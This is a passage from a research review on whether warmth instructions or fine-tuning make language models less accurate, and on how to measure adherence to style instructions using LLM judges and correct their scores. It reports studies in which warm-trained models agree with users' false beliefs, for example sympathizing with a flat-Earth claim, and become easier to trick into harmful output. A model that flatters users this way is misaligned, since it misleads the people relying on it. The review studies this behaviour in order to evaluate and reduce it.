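Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style. They told GPT-4o to use the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend" but keep every fact (the prompt is in the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*). They then fine-tuned five models, ranging in size from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewrites.

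SocioT Warmth, the proxy scorer used to measure warmth, uses GPT-2, an old and small language model, to compare how likely a text is after openings such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after openings such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' output warmer.

The models then answered questions in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst conditions.

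The gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. About 7 of those 11 points are present even without the suggestion, so only about 4 come from extra agreement with the user.

In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026) gives an example closer to the blurred letter. Most models say the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

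Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning of any kind would have done the same damage. They trained three of the models on the same conversations, but with replies in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

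Prompting is a more relevant test of a style instruction than training. When three of the original models received the warmth instructions in a system prompt, accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after training. The largest drops were 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B, both when the user stated a false belief. But the system prompt asked for much more than "be warm", telling the model to act like a close friend, validate the user's feelings and offer comfort with difficult information. A model that softens a correction under that prompt may be following it too literally, and the officer's two words might not have the same effect.

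### Warmth, or training of any kind?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the earlier study lacked a neutral control. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table shows the average accuracy loss in percentage points on the three question sets that both studies used, which cover trivia, common falsehoods and medicine.

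| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 9.0 | 5.3 |

On average, the original replies caused slightly larger losses (6.3 points) than the warm ones (5.9). Warmth can't explain losses that also occur without it, so this is a serious objection for small models. However, the result depends on DeepSeek, and warm replies caused slightly larger losses in the other two models.

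The question format may also hide some of the effect. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for medicine and common falsehoods, which leave a model little room to soften an answer. On trivia, the only one of the three sets with open answers, Llama lost 6 points and Qwen 9 with warm replies, compared with 2 and 5 with the original replies. DeepSeek again showed the opposite pattern.

The two studies may both be right about the models they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models, with about a tenth as many conversations, and of their own models, only the small one lost general knowledge. A cold style is also different from a neutral one, and directness may itself help with factual questions. The evidence that warmth causes errors is therefore stronger for larger models, and neither study shows that every way of producing warmth causes errors.

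In a further experiment that supports that last point, Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set that resembled the test questions and gave every reply a warm tone. Accuracy on the same three question sets stayed within 3 points of the original models'. But scores on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure fell by 9 to 23 points. Models trained to use a warm tone only for emotional support did better on that test in all three cases. The experiment had no neutral version, so it can't show how much of the fall warmth caused.

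Their prompting results were also mixed. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply lowered its trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%. The same prompt raised Llama's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved its medical reasoning score. GPT-4o-mini achieved its best trivia score when a prompt asked for warmth about feelings and directness about facts.

Shi and colleagues also tested SocioT Warmth on pairs of responses. It agreed with people about which response was more empathetic in only 31% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This is less damaging to the earlier study than it seems, because human raters had confirmed the difference in warmth there, and a reply can be empathetic without sounding like a friend.

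Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training also makes models easier to trick into producing harmful output, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found similar refusal rates before and after training. *FIGS* (2026) examines the opposite case, in which models are told to put accuracy first. With an ordinary system prompt, the eight recent models it tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were often sycophantic but rarely cold. The accuracy prompt made every model less sycophantic but also more likely to withhold validation that the situation called for, a trade-off that a single score for good behavior could have hidden.

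### Changes nobody asked for

Style instructions can also change other aspects of style. Chang and colleagues measure this by adding reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary and length to their 0-to-1 formality scale. The four scores place the text at a point in a four-dimensional space. If $z_0$ is the original text, $z^*$ the point the user wants and $\hat{z}$ the model's rewrite, the steering error is the distance between $z^*$ and $\hat{z}$. They split that error into two parts:

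$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\text{error along the requested direction}}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}$$

$$\text{orthogonality} = \frac{\text{error at right angles to it}}{\lVert \hat{z} - z_0 \rVert}$$

Miscalibration means changing the requested quality too much or too little. Orthogonality measures side effects, as a share of the total change.

Suppose the plain draft scores 0.4 for formality and 0.3 for reading difficulty. The officer wants formality at 0.7 and no other change, but the model returns a letter at 0.6 and 0.5. Formality has risen by 0.2 instead of the requested 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. Reading difficulty has also risen by 0.2. The letter has moved $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2}$, or 0.28, in total, so orthogonality is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71.

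Even for Llama 3.3 70B, which had the lowest median orthogonality (0.718), a typical rewrite moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects were nearly as large as those of smaller models.

Some qualities also tended to change together. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. Its steering error was higher when asked to make texts harder to read and less formal (0.535) than harder to read and more formal (0.404). A smaller model still produced large side effects when told to change nothing else. Conciseness and expertise also interacted in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), where responses to a prompt for conciseness won only 25.6% of comparisons for expertise.

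Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with different rewards, using only reading difficulty and formality. Lower values are better in both columns:

| Reward | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| For the requested change only | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| For avoiding side effects only | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| For both | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Rewarding the model only for making the requested change more than doubled the side effects, while rewarding it only for avoiding side effects made it worse at following the request. The untrained model had few side effects partly because it returned the original text unchanged for 13.2% of prompts.

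None of these scales measures content. If the blurred letter matched the plain draft in length, vocabulary and difficulty, it would show no side effects on these scales, even though it no longer contains the refusal.

### Strong effects and broken sentences

Pushing a model harder towards a quality can also damage its prose. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering a model's internal activations as ways to get models to include one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, when answering general prompts such as "Tell a story". An LLM judge scored each text 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for fluency and for following the prompt.

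To check the judge, the researchers rated 1,200 of the texts without knowing which method had produced them. Their agreement with the judge, measured by a weighted kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.78 for the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the prompt. In 176 cases, the researchers gave 1 for following the prompt and the judge gave 2. For example, one model answered "Explain a belief" by defining the word "belief", which the judge accepted. The judge was thus better at detecting the intended concept than at detecting losses in fluency or in following the prompt.

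When steering added the concept, fluency dropped sharply. One model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Prompting and fine-tuning added the concept more successfully and with less harm to fluency, and steering barely worked on models trained to follow instructions. Macocco and colleagues tested concepts and the removal of toxic language, so their results may not carry over to tone. Still, they suggest that an officer who types "be warm" into a chat assistant has little reason to expect broken sentences. Lost content is the greater risk, because the blurred letter still reads well and the officer may not notice the loss.

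### Separate scores or a joint one?

Researchers in text style transfer faced this problem before chat assistants were common. In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring how much the style changed, how much of the content survived, and whether a person could have written the result. They argued that comparisons need all three measures, since a system can score well on content just by copying its input.

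*Text Style Transfer Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) kept this division when it replaced older measures with an LLM judge. It has separate prompts for style, content and fluency, and one content prompt tells the judge to ignore "any differences in style or formatting". With that prompt, the judge needn't lower the warm letter's score for its new wording, as BLEU would.

Naturalness also needs its own check. Many researchers have measured it by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Mir and colleagues doubted that perplexity matches people's judgments of fluency, according to *Towards Robust and Semantically Organised Latent Representations for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2022). Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and their judge's fluency scores, partly because repetitive text is easy to predict.

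An evaluator who measures the three qualities separately still has to decide what counts as success. *Text Style Transfer* counts an output as successful only if it has the right style, keeps the meaning and reads fluently. An evaluator of style instructions could adopt that rule or score adherence alone.

A joint score, like an all-or-nothing checklist, doesn't show what went wrong, which is one reason to score adherence alone. Suppose one model's letters are warm 90% of the time and refuse clearly 80% of the time, while another's are warm 80% of the time and clear 90%. If the two kinds of failure are independent, both models get a joint score of 72%, although the first needs work on clarity and the second on tone. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that expert personas made responses deeper but less clear, and that the two effects partly canceled out in an overall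 score.

A joint score for tone and accuracy can also make it impossible to study how warmth affects accuracy. If only accurate replies counted as warm, Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't have asked whether warm models make more mistakes. Some mistakes also have nothing to do with tone. If a model gets the same fifth of medical questions wrong in its usual voice and in a warm one, it has followed the style instruction without becoming less accurate.

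Content rules can also be too strict. Troiano and colleagues note that some attributes lie between style and content, so changing them loses a substantial part of the content. The warm letter would also fail under a rule against any change of content, because it offers to go through the figures and the draft doesn't, although the officer might object to a promise she hadn't made.

The case for a joint score is that the officer wanted her refusal to be warm. The blurred letter is warm but no longer a refusal, so the model hasn't really done what she asked. Scoring warmth alone would even reward the model for leaving out the bad news, since it is much easier to sound kind without it. The training results of Chang and colleagues show how this can go wrong when the score is used as a reward.

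Separate averages don't solve that problem. If 90 of 100 letters are warm and 90 refuse clearly, the number that do both could be anywhere from 80 to 90. The officer needs that number because she can send only the letters that do both.

The better rule depends on where the content came from. When a user supplies the content, as the officer did, keeping its main points is part of the instruction, so a letter that loses the refusal shouldn't count as a success. When a user asks a warm assistant whether the Earth is flat, a kind but false answer follows the style instruction but fails separately on accuracy. In both cases, the evaluator should record warmth and content separately for each response. The blurred letter would then get a "yes" for warmth and a "no" for the refusal, and it wouldn't count among the letters the officer can send.

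## What makes a measurement of adherence more trustworthy?

Suppose a foundation wants to know how reliably its assistant follows the instruction "be warm" when it writes to rejected applicants, and an LLM judge rates 80 of 100 letters as warm. The foundation still wouldn't know how much of that 80% was due to the instruction, the model's usual manner, or the judge's mistakes. A careful evaluation can separate these.

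### Defining warmth by what a letter does

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measures how human-like chat models seem by breaking that impression into 14 behaviors, each with a short definition. Three are close to warmth: empathy (showing an understanding of the user's emotions or experiences), validation (treating the user's feelings and opinions as legitimate) and relatability (sharing similar feelings or experiences).

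To check the LLM judges that labeled most of these behaviors, 37 people rated 924 exchanges, with three raters per exchange. The table shows how well the raters agreed and how precise the judges' majority verdicts were, averaged over "yes" and "no".

| Behavior | Raters' agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | Judges' precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 55.6% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Relatability | 61.4% | 0.20 | 0.76 |
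| Validation | 69.9% | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Personal history | 87.5% | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The raters barely agreed about empathy (alpha = 0.11), so the foundation would gain little by replacing "warm" with "empathetic". They agreed much more about whether the model claimed a personal history, probably because they could point to the sentence that made the claim.

The officer should likewise ask about things a rater could underline. She might settle on four questions:

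1. Does the letter express regret about the refusal?
2. Does it credit the application with some worth?
3. Does it offer help that the applicant can use?
4. Is it free of endearments and enthusiasm that don't suit a refusal?

The first two adapt empathy and validation. Relatability is a poor fit, because the model would have to invent a rejected grant of its own. A letter counts as warm if it gets four yeses:

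| Letter | Regret | Worth | Help | No gushing | Warm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm letter | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Draft with "I'm sorry" | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Formal letter | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Gushing letter | yes | yes | no | no | no |

A fifth question, whether the letter clearly says no, belongs in a separate column so that an unclear refusal doesn't count as a letter she can send.

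The checklist could still miss what readers experience as warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues tested their own list on 1,101 people, who each talked to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show the 14 behaviors and the other to avoid them. Participants rated the first version 4.00 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. This supports the list as a whole, but all the behaviors changed together, so it doesn't show that empathy in particular made a difference.

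The foundation could run a smaller test by asking people who haven't seen the checklist how warm the letters feel. If these readers don't rate letters with four yeses as warmer than the rest, the officer has chosen the wrong questions.

### Isolating the instruction

The model should write to the same 100 applicants three times, once told to "be warm", once given no style instruction, and once told the opposite, such as "be curt", with the rest of the prompt unchanged. In a similar way, Ibrahim and colleagues compared their two versions of Gemini with one that had no special instructions. The version told to show the behaviors showed them more often than the ordinary one, and the version told to avoid them showed them less often.

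Suppose the judge passes 80% of letters written with "be warm", 53% of those written without it and 4% of those written with "be curt". The "be warm" instruction then seems to add 27 percentage points to the pass rate, and the other 53 come from the model's default tone.

Letters that the model was told to make curt test both the model and the judge. If 50 of them passed as warm, either the model wasn't following instructions about tone or the judge couldn't recognize a cold letter. Reading ten of them would probably show which.

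Assessors shouldn't know which instruction produced a letter. Someone who knows that the model was told to be warm may score the letter more generously. The evaluator should shuffle the 300 letters, remove openings such as "Here's a warmer version", and ask the same questions about each one. Assessors still need the application and the officer's description of the applicant.

If "be warm" is a standing instruction for a chat assistant, measuring adherence requires more than one response per applicant. In the anthropomorphism study, at least half of the first appearances of nine behaviors came after the model's first response.

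### Which remedies improve a judge?

**Separate questions.** IF-RewardBench's judges ranked responses better with a checklist, although strong judges gained little on simple requests. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) summarizes work by Huynh and colleagues on essays and instruction following, which found that a separate call for each criterion tends to help and a more complex rubric hurts. In Han and Kim's own tests, merely presenting a rubric as a list didn't help, and agreement among judges fell slightly on two datasets. Asking four questions in separate calls is sensible, but asking forty would probably be worse.

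Yes/no answers also seem easier to reproduce than answers on a three-level scale. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that dropping the middle level raised agreement between people and judges by about 20 points, to a macro-F1 of 0.72–0.76. Part of that gain comes from having fewer labels, since random guessing scores about 0.33 with three equally common labels and 0.50 with two. With four yes/no questions, the officer can still see which letters came close.

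Rewriting a question that judges disagree about may not bring their answers closer to those of experts. Han and Kim had an LLM rewrite the parts of rubrics that five judges disagreed about most. On news summaries, this raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges by 0.069, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and casual dialogue, neither kind of agreement met the study's criteria for improvement. The judges may have settled on a shared interpretation that people don't hold, so the officer should decide what an unclear question means.

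Evidence is mixed on whether giving judges examples helps. Huynh and colleagues found that representative examples do, but Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, found no systematic improvement across 20 datasets with older models. The kind of example may matter. In pilot tests for the anthropomorphism study, showing judges both positive and negative examples produced more false positives, while showing only negative examples made them more precise. For warmth, the gushing letter would be a useful negative example.

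Letting a judge model reason before it gives a verdict has helped in some tests but not in others. In tests by Wen and colleagues, switching off reasoning lowered GLM-4.6's ranking correlation from 0.422 to 0.284, but Qwen-3-32B's only from 0.285 to 0.253. Bavaresco and colleagues found no reliable gain from asking older models to think step by step. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared low and medium reasoning effort in ten models and found no difference in accuracy. However, those models were marking exam answers with the correct answer provided, and they averaged 96.5%, which left little room for improvement. It seems wise to leave reasoning on, but to test whether more of it helps before increasing it.

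Taking five repeated votes helped GLM-4.6 moderately but barely helped Qwen-3-32B. In the anthropomorphism study, each judge gave the same answer in all three samples so often that the researchers suggest taking only one sample. The officer can run the judge twice on 50 letters and pay for more votes only if its answers change.

Combining three different models as judges reduced the average error in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tests by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. Combining judges helps most when one is too generous and another too strict.

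However, judges often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared LLM judges with two classifiers that return probabilities instead of text. When one of the classifiers, Jev, was most confident in a wrong answer, LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50.3% if the errors had been independent. Even if all three judges on a panel pass the gushing letter, the foundation still needs a person to read it.

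### Which design choices matter most?

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also varied the judge's rating scale and the detail of its prompt. They used 120 combinations of model, scale and prompt to rate over 500 sentences each for sentiment and toxicity, then compared the ratings with those of 10 to 15 people per sentence.

They conclude that the choice of model matters most, but their toxicity figures support this less clearly. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average rating by 0.19 points on a 1–7 scale, compared with 0.15 for changing only the model or only the level of detail. Much of that effect came from a scale running from −3 to 3, on which judges rated sentences as too toxic. For sentiment, all three choices had small effects, and the model had the largest at 0.08.

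Each model tended to rate either too high or too low, in the same direction on both tasks, but none was consistently the most accurate. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the toxicity setups and ninth in two others, so a good result with one prompt and scale may not carry over to another.

More detailed prompts improved agreement with people on toxicity (alpha rose from 0.910 to 0.941) but made almost no difference on sentiment. On the exam answers, detailed prompts mainly made judges stricter. False passes fell from 81.3% to 52.4% of the judges' errors, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

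None of these tasks involved style instructions, and the sentences were much shorter than a letter. Still, judging warmth is probably more like judging toxicity than marking answers against a key, because people disagree more about warmth than about whether an answer matches a key. The officer should expect the setup to affect the results, keep it identical for all three sets of letters, and use the same judge throughout a comparison.

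### Checking the judge against people

A judge can be too generous or too strict. MCJudgeBench's judges often gave full credit for partial compliance, but the three judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) were too strict. They agreed with 89–98% of the experts' verdicts that a response had missed a requirement, but with only 22–49% of the verdicts that it had met one.

Bavaresco and colleagues recommend testing LLM judges against human labels for the task at hand. But an analysis cited by Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that fewer than 8% of language-generation studies with an LLM judge explicitly checked it against human judgments.

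The check should measure two rates separately: sensitivity, the share of warm letters that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of letters that aren't warm that it fails. Suppose these are 95% and 60%, and 73% of the letters are warm. A random sample of 50 then contains only about 14 letters that aren't warm, so the specificity estimate has a margin of error of about ±26 percentage points. A sample of 200 contains about 55 such letters, which reduces the margin to about ±13 points.

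A random sample therefore needs to be fairly large to contain enough failures. The curt letters would add more, but they are too easy to catch. A judge that catches all of them may still pass the draft with "I'm sorry". Picking letters because the judge marked them as failures would also distort both rates.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes labeling a small pilot sample, perhaps 10 passes and 10 failures, and using it to decide which kind needs more labels. For the judge above, the best split is close to even, although failures make up only about a quarter of the letters.

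### Correcting the score

If $p$ is the share of letters that the judge passes, $q_1$ its sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity, the estimated share that are really warm is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If the judge passes 80% of letters, the estimated share that are warm is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. Out of 100 letters, the judge would then pass about 69 of the 73 warm ones and 11 of the other 27, which adds up to the 80 observed.

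The uncorrected score can also be too low. When more than 89% of the letters are warm, this judge wrongly fails more letters than it wrongly passes.

Chance matters too. The 95% margin of error for a score of 80% on 100 letters is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.078,$$

or about ±8 percentage points. Correcting the score removes the bias but makes the margin wider, because the formula divides by 0.55 and the judge's two rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes all these sources of error. The next table applies its basic version to the example, assuming people have labeled 200 random letters written with "be warm".

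| Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Judge on 100 letters, uncorrected | ±8, around a biased score |
| Judge on 100 letters, corrected | ±16 |
| Judge on 1,000 letters, corrected | ±9 |
| The 200 human labels alone | ±6 |
| The 200 labels, adjusted using the judge on 1,000 more letters | ±5 |

With a judge this weak, the officer would do better to use the 200 human labels and ignore the corrected score. Scoring more letters, however many, would not bring the corrected score's margin below about ±8. If the judge's specificity were 90% instead of 60%, the corrected score on 1,000 letters would have a margin of about ±5 and would be worth using.

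The last row uses PPI++, which starts with the average of the human labels and adjusts it if the judge passes a different share of letters in the large set than in the labeled one. The size of the adjustment depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human labels, so a poor judge has little influence. Lee and colleagues warn that methods of this kind can be biased when the labeled examples differ from the texts to be scored. That warning doesn't apply here because the labeled letters are a random sample from the same condition.

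The officer needs to check the judge's accuracy separately on each of the three sets of letters. Letters written without the instruction may fail more obviously, and the judge might catch 90% of those failures. The corrected score for these letters would then be about 51% instead of 53%, and the instruction's effect would be about 22 points. If she reused the 60% specificity from the "be warm" letters, she would get 24% and an effect of 49 points. The error is easier to notice with the curt letters, of which the judge passed 4%, because the same shortcut gives an impossible −65%.

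Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can reverse their ranking. In a case study, he compared two models' answers to biology questions and measured judge quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance. One judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. When he applied the judge's error rates for one model to both, he got a confident estimate that the better model was worse. PPI++ with separate labels for each model was more dependable in his simulations.

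### When a proxy scorer still helps

A sentiment score is still useful as a quick check alongside the judge. The officer can compute it for every letter and send raters the letters where the score and the judge's verdict differ.

Evaluators shouldn't use the proxy to settle such cases. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, VADER and a similar tool, TextBlob, made larger errors on individual sentences than the LLM judges did. The tools were closer to people's ratings on average only because their overestimates and underestimates largely canceled out.

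Sending doubtful cases to another LLM instead of a person is cheaper but may add little accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a classifier that decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to an LLM judge. This saved a lot of money, since the LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers. But even with the best confidence cutoff, chosen in hindsight, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, and the LLM was usually wrong about the same cases as the classifier.

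Raters should also read some letters on which the proxy and the judge agree. The gushing letter scores high for sentiment, and a judge that mistakes gushing for warmth would pass it, so raters who read only the disagreements would never see it. The labels used for error correction must come from the random sample rather than the disagreements, because the letters that cause disagreement are unusually difficult.

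### Cost and disputed words

Asking three judges five separate questions about each of 300 letters takes 4,500 calls. Han and Kim paid about $237 for roughly 130,000 calls, and at that rate the judging would cost the foundation about $8. Human labeling takes much longer. If three people each spend two minutes on each of 200 letters, they need 20 hours in total for one condition. The foundation would have to repeat at least part of that labeling for a new model, judge or instruction, since any of these could change the judge's error rates.

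Collecting more labels can't settle what a disputed word means. The correction assumes that each letter either is or isn't warm, but if raters are split over the gushing letter, the judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on whose answer the evaluator treats as correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds that accounting for several acceptable ratings can change which judge an evaluator selects and what the evaluation concludes about a model. The officer can choose one meaning for her own letters, but people who build a benchmark from thousands of strangers' "be warm" instructions usually can't ask what each stranger meant. They would have to report a separate score for each meaning or leave out the disputed cases.
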